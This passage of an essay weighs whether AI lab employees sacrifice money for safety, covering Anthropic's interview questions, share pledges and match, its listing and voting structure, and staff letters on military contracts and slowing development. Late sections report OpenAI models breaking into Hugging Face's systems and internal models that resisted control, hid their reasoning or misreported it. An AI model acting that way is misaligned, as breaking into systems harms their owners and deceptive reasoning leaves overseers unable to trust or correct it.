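A researcher indifferent to both money and safety might still have turned Meta down because she liked her colleagues. Twenty employees followed Murati from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, and MacLellan notes her reputation for emotional intelligence and lack of ego. Later departures from Murati's company showed that this kind of loyalty can be strong without lasting long.

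Research freedom matters too, as it did to Stern's biologists. In 2025 DeepMind reportedly introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But the rules can't fully explain why so many of its staff went to Anthropic, which also keeps valuable methods secret. Asked in an interview why Claude was so good at writing code, Amodei said the company didn't discuss that externally.

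Confidence that an employer will stay ahead technically is harder to separate from the other motives. A researcher who thinks Anthropic will build the most capable models can expect more interesting work, more valuable shares and a better chance of making powerful AI safe. She might sincerely cite safety as her reason for staying without knowing whether she would stay for that reason alone.

Deitke at Vercept and Tulloch at Thinking Machines both reportedly turned down very large sums at first, though neither company has a comparable safety mission, so refusals by Anthropic staff don't by themselves indicate concern about AI risk. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 is more informative because, as Lazzaro points out, his new job was almost identical to his old one. He can't have moved for a different research topic, though he may have wanted more resources, better colleagues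 or Anthropic shares.

The most informative refusals would come from people who held few unvested shares and had an offer from an equally advanced company. Neither Anthropic nor Meta has published a list of who received offers, so nobody can yet count such refusals.

### The interview question about worthless stock

Anthropic also looks for commitment by asking about it in a culture interview, which every candidate has. The question is about a safety decision that makes the stock worthless, though accounts of the wording differ. According to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), a former employee said the company suggests questions without fully scripting them. Some applicants remember being asked about a stock crash, and others about safety and revenue more generally. Two former employees said the question was not part of the process in their time, while posts on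 Blind suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025.

The candidate on Blind who admitted that they would not be happy also said they wanted to combine doing good with building a self-sustaining business. The post is unverified, and we don't know whether the candidate was rejected because of this answer. If the interviewer did dislike it, as the candidate thought, the interviewer may have misjudged it. Someone can be miserable about losing a fortune and still support the decision that destroyed it, and their support is arguably more convincing because they feel the loss.

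Candidates also know what Anthropic wants to hear, since its careers page says everyone is there for the mission. Some pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, according to Fore. The founder of one coaching company mentioned a $200,000 salary increase. With a raise that size, $4,000 of coaching pays for itself within a year, on average, if it raises the chance of an offer by two percentage points. A sincere candidate and a well-rehearsed one will give much the same answer, and an honest candidate who hasn't prepared may do worse than either.

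The question may still do some good by warning recruits what to expect. A few might withdraw, and the rest will find it harder to complain if the company later puts safety first. Anthropic also asks candidates about a moral quandary they have faced, which is a better test because a former colleague could confirm what they did. But since Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay, a candidate who would work there for half the money can't prove it by accepting less.

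## Anthropic's share pledges and stock market listing

Anthropic's staff can show commitment by giving away their shares, though not by accepting lower pay. The founders have promised to give away most of their shares, and many employees have pledged some of theirs. These pledges involve far more money than any of the resignations. But those who donate to charity also get matching shares from the company and, since the listing, votes, so their motives are harder to work out.

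### The listing

A company must file an S-1, or prospectus, with the US securities regulator before listing. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June 2026, published the document on 26 October and filled in most of the missing figures a week later, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for its aim of developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit, in the 318-page document. Anthropic also warned investors that it might not achieve this aim and that advanced AI could pose existential risks.

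The shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. Anthropic itself sold most of the 980 million shares in the offering, and existing holders sold 23.65 million, according to Mint. Financial Express reports that each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares. Since

7 × 3,378,378 ≈ 23.65 million,

the founders were the only existing holders who sold in the offering itself. Each received about $280 million before tax and fees, and kept more than 98% of a holding of roughly 240 million shares.

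The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). Onvista's *Anthropic* (2026) shows that they had traded at about $73 by 27 November. The founders and staff pledged shares rather than fixed sums, so the value of their pledges moves with the share price.

### The founders' 80%

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged 80% of their equity in the company to charity. KSL values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion, about a third of KSL's figure.

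A founder with 240 million shares had about $20 billion at the offer price. Giving away 80% of it would leave

$20 billion × 0.2 = $4 billion.

No founder would have to live differently to keep the pledge, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo expected to be left with about $350,000 when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Still, $16 billion can buy a great deal of power, and someone who cared only about wealth would have no reason to give it away. But the founders haven't given it away yet, and Anthropic calls the pledge voluntary and revocable in the prospectus, so a founder could back out.

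The founders may also have a reason to give slowly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a company called Founder LLC, and that they can lose their place in it by selling too many shares. If gifts count towards the limit, a founder who gave away too many shares could lose their say in how Anthropic develops AI. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) points out that the first draft of the prospectus had no founder share, so the founders added this control while preparing to list.

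Donors can keep voting rights over shares they give away. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has permanent authority to vote 4.6 million shares that now belong to charitable accounts, according to Financial Express. Some giving has therefore already happened, but these shares, worth about $380 million at the offer price, amount to only about 2% of his own stake.

### How the staff match works

Anthropic's early job advertisements promised to add three shares for every one an employee gave to charity, up to half of her equity grant. Later advertisements offered one for one, up to a quarter of the grant. An early hire who gives $1 million in shares therefore directs

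$1 million + 3 × $1 million = $4 million

to charity. To get the full match, she must have been granted at least $2 million in shares. A later hire who gives $1 million directs $2 million, and must have been granted at least $4 million.

Giving $1 million in shares costs her less than $1 million in spending money. If she had paid almost nothing for them and held them long enough to qualify for the long-term rate, federal and Californian taxes could take about 37% of the proceeds of a sale. She would keep $630,000. By giving the shares away instead, she gives up

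$630,000 ÷ $4 million ≈ 16 cents

for each dollar that reaches charity. The later hire gives up about 32 cents, and a colleague whose gift isn't matched gives up 63 cents. All three can also deduct the gift from their taxable income, which lowers these costs further.

So a matched gift from an early hire shows only that she would rather give charity a dollar than keep 16 cents. Many mildly generous people would make that trade. Gifts above the cap are better evidence of generosity because they cost the donor four times as much per dollar the charity receives. If most donors stopped exactly at the cap, we could infer that the match was a large part of why they gave. Anthropic hasn't published the distribution of pledges, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

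The other shareholders bear most of the burden of the match, because issuing new shares reduces the percentage of the company they own. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic told prospective investors about a large non-cash charge for the match. Anthropic also publishes a profit figure that excludes the charge. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million, but its adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable contributions, was $2.46 billion.

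Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September 2026. Using a price of about $95 a share, the technology news site TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

The $53 billion follows from the number of reserved shares, but the $23 billion is much less certain. If every pledge had come from an early hire with a three-for-one match, staff would have pledged only

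550 million × $95 ÷ 3 ≈ $17 billion.

If later hires had made all the pledges, they would have pledged $52 billion. TechCrunch's estimate implies that about two thirds of the pledged shares come from people with the better match.

At $95 a share, $23 billion is about 240 million shares. At the end of September, staff held options and restricted stock units covering 2.8 billion shares, plus any shares they owned outright, so they had pledged less than 9% of their equity on average. This average includes people who pledged half of their grants and people who pledged nothing.

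### The company's own fund

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* reports that the company owns the fund and said it wouldn't use the money for political donations or lobbying. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the board could add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by half, but that Anthropic announced the plan without saying who would oversee the fund. The first commitment was $200 million for research into how AI affects workers.

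| Commitment | Shares | Value at $83 a share | What could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Each founder can withdraw |
| Staff pledges | About 240 million (estimate) | $20 billion | Staff may not carry out pledges they haven't yet paid |
| Company match | More than 550 million | $46 billion | Depends on staff making their gifts |
| Public Benefit Fund | About 850 million | $71 billion | Anthropic decides how to spend it |

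All shareholders bear the cost of the fund, so it is weak evidence of what any employee would sacrifice. The fund also came at a useful time for the company. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to list while the public was becoming more hostile to AI. Bella DeVaan, who studies the donations of the very rich at the Institute for Policy Studies, had already objected to AI companies deciding for themselves what they owe the public (Fortune, 2026).

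### Which pledges bind

Many staff are expected to give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by a charity. A donor puts shares into the account, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends which organisations should get the money. The donor can't take the shares back, but US law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so it could stay in the account for years.

It is less clear whether a pledge binds an employee who still holds the shares. UA.News notes that the final total depends on whether staff fulfil their commitments. American courts sometimes enforce written pledges to charity, especially when the charity has relied on the money, but the charity would have to know about the pledge and be willing to sue a donor. Anthropic's reserve of 550 million shares doesn't show whether staff must give, because it covers what the company owes if they do.

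Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL, and the founders' main restrictions last for a year. Someone who had not fulfilled a pledge by early December 2026 therefore wasn't necessarily reconsidering it.

The Giving Pledge offers some evidence of whether people keep promises like these. Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched it in 2010 as a moral commitment by billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (DeVaan et al., 2025) concluded that 8 of the 22 American signatories who had died had given away half. Among the living Americans who signed in the first year, it found only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, who had done so. The pledge's organisers disputed the report, and living signatories still have time. Many have given away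 billions while their fortunes grew even faster.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He thought AI donors might act faster because they see their technology as promising and dangerous. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic staff, also expects them to give quickly, but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

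The match gives Anthropic's staff a reason to follow through that Giving Pledge signatories lack. But keeping the promise has become more expensive. An employee who pledged shares worth $1 million in March 2025 would be giving up about $20 million at the offer price, even after some dilution. She may not have expected such a large increase when she made the pledge. If she can still withdraw and chooses not to, her decision in 2027 will be better evidence of her values than the original promise.

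### Votes for donors

Anthropic created Class E stock for employees other than the founders. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, its holders can vote on limited matters but have no claim on profits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus on his blog thezvi, found that each employee's votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity.

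With 240 million shares pledged, an early hire who pledged one million of them would have

1 ÷ 240 ≈ 0.4%

of the votes. A colleague who sold a million shares and quietly gave the cash to charity would apparently get none for doing so.

In *Practical Reason*, Bourdieu argued that people can treat a gift as generous partly because nobody states what the giver will get in return. A delay before the return also helps, because it lets both sides see each gift as a free act. Anthropic's corporate charter states what a pledger gets in return. If Bourdieu is right, colleagues should now admire a pledge less, since they can see it as a way to buy votes.

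People who pledged in 2023 could hardly have done so for the votes, though. Anthropic was still asking shareholders to approve the new structure in September 2026, when The Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1pc voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* described a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If influence matters to donors, new pledges should have increased after staff learned about Class E. Anthropic could test this by comparing pledges before and after, allowing for the listing, which also made people richer and gave them a reason to think about tax.

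There is a reasonable case for giving votes to donors. If votes depended on shares held, the employees with the most to lose from caution would have the most say, whereas donors have at least agreed to give up part of their stake. But the company matches no more than half of an early hire's grant, so someone who pledged a million matched shares must have been granted at least two million. She may have more to lose from a fall in the share price than a colleague who was granted few shares and pledged none, and she also has more votes. One vote per employee would have given staff a voice without giving the largest donors extra votes.

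Class E could affect safety decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the company's directors. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would let people with billions of dollars in shares override the trustees, although the founders have promised most of their shares to charity and employees have promised some of theirs.

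### Charity and the share price

A pledge doesn't remove the conflict between safety and the share price. Suppose the early hire in the example is deciding whether to support a delay that would lower the price by 10%. If she planned to keep her $1 million in shares, the delay would cost her $100,000. If she had promised them to charity, it would cost her chosen charities $400,000, because the matching shares would lose value too. The more she cares about those charities, the stronger her reason to oppose the delay.

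The same applies to the founders, whose pledges would grow by about $11 billion if the offer price rose 10%, enough to pay for a great deal of malaria prevention. A founder who would be ashamed to take a risk with AI to get richer might feel differently about taking it to save children's lives. Charitable motives could therefore produce the same motivated beliefs as selfish ones, and people may be less suspicious of them.

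Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL. The non-profit still gains if the shares rise. An employee could remove more of the conflict of interest by selling her shares and giving the cash to charity, or by giving them to a donor-advised fund that sells them immediately. The lock-up prevents most of this until 2027. The match also encourages staff to keep their shares until they can donate them, which may be partly why buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers early in 2026.

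### Moral licensing

Staff who pledge might also become less careful at work, which would be a case of moral licensing. An employee who has promised half of her shares to charity might feel she has done her part and go along with a release she would otherwise have opposed.

John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested a workplace version of this in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, a 2017 field experiment. They hired people for a short job and told some of them that the employer was giving to charity. The number who cheated the employer by shirking rose by about 20%. List also worked with Hedblom and Hickman on the data-entry business in which a social purpose attracted faster and more accurate workers. A company's good works might therefore attract better staff but also lead some of them to behave worse once hired.

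The wider evidence for moral licensing is weak. In a well-known 2009 experiment, Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked 46 students to write about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words. Those who used flattering words then gave an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $2.71 in the neutral group and $5.30 in the unflattering one. Irene Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried three times to replicate findings from this research and failed each time. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) reanalysed the published studies and found that the effect became much smaller, and possibly vanished, once they corrected for unpublished results.

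Doing good can also make people behave better afterwards, because they want to stay consistent. *Paying to Be Nice* (Gneezy et al., 2012) found that people were more likely to help again if their first good deed had cost them something, and less likely if it had cost them nothing. If the same is true at Anthropic, employees who have already transferred shares should be more careful afterwards than those who have only made a revocable promise. However, the study used small sums and short periods, and nobody has tested the idea on AI staff. Moral licensing is a possible side effect of Anthropic's scheme, but the evidence is too weak to assume that it happens.

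### Selling and giving at OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic's staff had fewer chances to sell shares before the listing than OpenAI's did. In Anthropic's 2025 buyback, people with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, up to a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder. OpenAI raised its own limit to $30 million per person in October 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic opened a tender offer for up to $6 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's programmes had been smaller than OpenAI's.

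OpenAI's staff found it harder to give shares directly. OpenAI let some current and former staff donate equity in late 2025, after years of requests from employees, The Verge reported. It has announced nothing like Anthropic's three-for-one match. An OpenAI employee who sold shares, paid the tax and gave away the rest would have given up a dollar of spending money for every dollar that reached charity, before any deduction, compared with 16 cents in the Anthropic example. This larger sacrifice would probably go unnoticed, because nobody counts such gifts.

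TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are more generous than OpenAI's. Anthropic set up a scheme that makes giving cheap, and its prospectus shows how many shares it has reserved to match the gifts. OpenAI's charitable stake is mostly held by its non-profit foundation, which had about 26% of the business after the 2025 restructuring, compared with the roughly 20% that Anthropic says its founders, staff and company have together committed. Neither percentage measures what an ordinary employee gave up.

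In 2015 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, made a larger pledge than Anthropic's founders, promising to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. Zuckerberg made clear that he intended to keep control of the company, and few of Meta's critics took the pledge as evidence that he would put safety before growth. By the same standard, the pledge by Anthropic's founders is evidence of what they want to do with their wealth, but much weaker evidence of how they will run the company.

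### Who will get the money

Sincerely committed donors are likely to make some gifts that nobody matches and that they can't take back. They are also likely to be willing to fund work that could hurt Anthropic's share price. People who want status are likely to prefer gifts that others will hear about, that bring influence, or that go to organisations friendly to their employer.

The evidence is mixed on whether donors pledge for publicity. The founders announced their pledge and repeated it in the prospectus. Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have also publicly promised to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, according to Transformer, and the company doesn't match those donations. Anthropic hasn't published a list of staff who pledged, and donor-advised funds allow anonymous grants. A donor who mainly wanted fame would do better to set up a foundation in her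 own name, but some donors may only want the respect of colleagues and friends, who could know about a pledge without any announcement.

Most of the money hasn't yet reached its final recipients. Observers expect much of it to go to AI safety research and to groups connected to effective altruism, including global health charities. Woo suggests in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that wild animals could benefit too. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told KSL that he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. Helping shrimp probably won't impress the general public, but it can earn respect among effective altruists. It is also unlikely to affect Anthropic's share price.

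Gifts to AI safety groups could create a new conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits that might carry out these reviews. A reviewer that depended on those donations could have a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic's staff, even if it owned no shares in the company.

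Some critics also fear that donors will pay for research that lets companies keep building, and neglect groups that want to stop them. Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that little of the money would go to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international ban on superintelligence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Tuna and Moskovitz fund, of refusing to support her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.

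An employee might have honest reasons for refusing to fund PauseAI, such as thinking that its campaigns don't work or that a halt would let less careful developers catch up. Anthropic says that slowing down has to happen across the industry. But the worry about other developers catching up doesn't apply to an international ban, which would bind Anthropic's rivals too. Carlsmith supports an enforced global halt, and colleagues who agree with him could give part of their shares to organisations that campaign for one.

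A large, unmatched gift to such a campaign would be hard to explain as self-interest, especially if the donor kept enough Anthropic shares to lose money if the campaign succeeded. Nobody has reported such a gift, but someone could have made one anonymously. A gift to an anti-poverty charity such as GiveDirectly may be just as generous, but it is very little evidence of whether the donor would support delaying a dangerous model.

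## Staff pressure over military contracts and the pace of development

Some staff have asked their employers to turn down military contracts, to help slow the whole industry or, in a few cases, to stop training new models. Unlike giving shares to charity, meeting these demands would require the companies to earn less. The demands vary widely in how much they would cost the companies and in how much risk staff have taken by making them.

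### Project Maven

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help select targets. When staff found out, about 4,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Managers resisted at first, but in June 2018 they told staff that Google wouldn't renew the contract. The company then published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

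Dropping Maven cost Google very little. Emails leaked at the time suggested that the work might grow from $15 million a year to $250 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $137 billion in 2018, so even the larger figure was only

$250 million ÷ $137 billion ≈ 0.2%

of it. If the share price had fallen by the same proportion, an engineer with $500,000 in stock would have lost about $1,000. The protest is good evidence that thousands of staff disliked the work, since ending it brought them no money. But it doesn't show what they would have done if the contract had been worth a third of the company. Those who resigned gave up their salaries and unvested stock, although a Google engineer could easily find another well-paid job in 2018.

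Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google removed its explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public principles in February 2025. Maven had continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

### The 2026 letters on military use

Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" while the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

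Staff at those two companies responded in late February with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse the same two uses. The letter had more than 450 signatures when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* appeared. Almost 400 came from Google and the rest from OpenAI, and about half of the signers withheld their names. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. The Decoder reports that more than 100 Google AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's.

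The open letter's signers thought the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this tactic would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). If both companies refused, neither would lose business to the other. But Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to classified work that week, so the Pentagon would still have had a supplier.

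Altman told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. The Pentagon then stopped using Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Some OpenAI staff objected, some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of hardware and robotics, left. Altman apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. It is hard to say how much the staff's objections contributed, because customers could also put immediate financial pressure on the company.

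Some employees of rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the supply chain label. If Anthropic won, it could compete with their employers for military work again, so owning shares in those companies gave them no reason to sign. But signing would not hurt the job prospects of anyone who hoped to work at Anthropic.

In April, more than 600 Google staff asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to reject a classified military contract, even though this would mean losing business to rivals that had already signed deals. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter. It eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, but Google made the deal and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

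Under Google's contract, its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that nothing obliges the Pentagon to respect this. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, posted under his own name that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called its terms "shameful". Sofia Liguori, an engineer there, complained to Bloomberg that the company mainly asked worried staff to trust its leaders to sign good contracts, according to The Next Web. Both publicly criticised a decision their employer had made or was about to make, which is riskier than signing a list anonymously.

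### Why Google gave way only once

Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, who study protests by technology workers, argue in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) that workers claim a say over AI systems on three grounds. They may be subject to a system themselves, want control over what their labour produces, or know things about the system that outsiders don't. The protesters at Google mostly claimed control over what their labour produced. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had taken pride in "doing AI for good" and now feared that the military would use their work to harm people.

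An employer can ignore such a claim if it doesn't need the workers' cooperation. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said layoffs had since weakened employees' bargaining position and companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. She also said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, making it harder for staff to organise. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the 2026 contract because Google had never clearly announced it.

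Google also had more to lose by refusing. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included $54.6 billion for a single group working on autonomous warfare, according to The Next Web. Google could win only a fraction of this, but the total is more than 200 times the largest annual figure in the Maven emails. Managers could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms and that the government had punished Anthropic for refusing.

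These protests are a small test of al-Gharbi's theory that elites protest most when their own careers are in trouble. Engineers had more reason to worry about their jobs in 2026 than in 2018, yet only about 1,000 signed, compared with 4,000 in 2018. Alphabet's workforce had roughly doubled, so the proportion who signed fell to about an eighth of its 2018 level. This is weak evidence against the theory, because people who fear for their jobs may care just as much but be more afraid to sign.

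### A letter that the bosses signed too

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, more than 1,200 staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had spoken to many signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

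Signing this statement was much safer than signing the letters about military contracts. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language. Employees therefore had a reason to sign whether they feared AI or wanted to please their bosses.

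A 28 July copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatures. Of these, 267 (about 24%) are anonymous, compared with roughly half on the February letter. People seem more willing to give their names when their employer agrees with them. Some of the 267 anonymous signers may have worked at companies that hadn't endorsed the statement, or may have wanted to avoid online abuse.

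| Company | Signatures in the 28 July copy | Estimated share of staff who had signed by that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% (DeepMind) |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |

The percentages come from a count by Andrew Trask that appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). They are rough because he used slightly later signature totals and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

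When OpenAI's share sale was at risk in November 2023, 97% of its staff signed a letter within a day or so, while 3.3% signed the 2026 statement about the safety of the world. The two figures are not directly comparable, because staff in 2023 faced an emergency at their own company and a lot of pressure from colleagues, and the organisers in 2026 seem to have concentrated on senior people.

Some signers wanted more than the statement asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Theories of the professional class predict that technical staff will seldom make such blunt proposals. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too soft, because it said only that a good future was "not guaranteed" even though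 many experts fear that AI could destroy civilisation.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was improving too quickly for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two would also bind its rivals, and Anthropic likewise said in its prospectus that any slowing had to be industry-wide.

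Amodei wrote that coordination would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to go public. An agreement that keeps competitors from overtaking one another favors the company in the lead.

The plan would protect Anthropic's lead if it let every company improve its models by the same amount each year, but a fixed cap on capability would let competitors catch up. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all run competitors, supported the plan. They would have had less reason to support it if it helped only Anthropic, though all four companies might benefit from rules that smaller ones couldn't afford to follow.

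Calling for a rule that binds every developer costs a founder much less than stopping alone. If a lone halt would halve Anthropic's share price and an industry-wide slowdown would lower it by 10%, a founder with $20 billion in shares, roughly what each held at the offer price, would lose $10 billion from the halt and $2 billion from the slowdown. For an engineer with $5 million in shares and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of changing the outcome, the expected losses are $250 and $50. She has more reason to worry about her managers' reaction, and they are unlikely to punish her for agreeing with the chief executive.

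In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that it could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also said that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

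Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic sometimes does this, but didn't think it always does. He also wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on his blog thezvi, he asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If Amodei said no, fear of losing to competitors couldn't be his only reason for carrying on.

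### Whether stopping alone would achieve anything

Many staff who want the industry to slow down think their own company would achieve little by stopping alone. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and stops for a year. Its closest rival catches up after three months and keeps going, so the halt delays the most advanced AI by three months at most. By the end of the year, the company that stopped is nine months behind. It might also lose researchers to the rival, which would shorten the delay.

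Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. The military cases support the comparison. Other contractors took over the work on Maven when Google left, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from a company's own model. A model that OpenAI was testing helped break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI could switch it off without waiting for Anthropic or China. Amodei's own theory also strengthens the case for acting alone. He thinks responsible companies can start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy their good practices, and OpenAI did promise to admit evaluators soon after Anthropic made the same promise. If a company's example can spread that practice, it might also encourage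 others to pause, though rivals would give up far more by copying a pause.

An employee who says it would be useless for one company to halt development alone may be right. That belief also gives her a convenient reason to keep working and collecting shares, so she could sincerely hold it because of the evidence or because it suits her. Her view on a dangerous model inside her own company is more informative, because there she can't use competition as a reason to continue.

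### What staff told Axios in November

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said the models had become hard, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

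Several employees told Mills that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and staff who knew about the models feared that their leaders would put profit first. This criticism is harsher than anything in the July statement.

The sources weren't a random sample, and Mills doesn't say how many wanted training to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 employees between them on LinkedIn in July, so two dozen people can describe the mood only among those they know. But the report is consistent with earlier evidence. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern" among researchers after the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) quoted the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, it weakens the idea that owning shares reduces concern, since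 senior staff usually own the most, though they also know more about the models and many joined because they were already worried.

If talk of a model too powerful to release was meant as advertising, it went badly. Democratic politicians called for oversight, and Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in early trading that morning, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. Nobody has shown that the report caused the fall, but a source who held shares could have guessed that it wouldn't help the share price.

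| Demand | Likely cost to the employer | Risk to the person asking |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Project Maven (2018) | Very small | Moderate, with other jobs easy to find |
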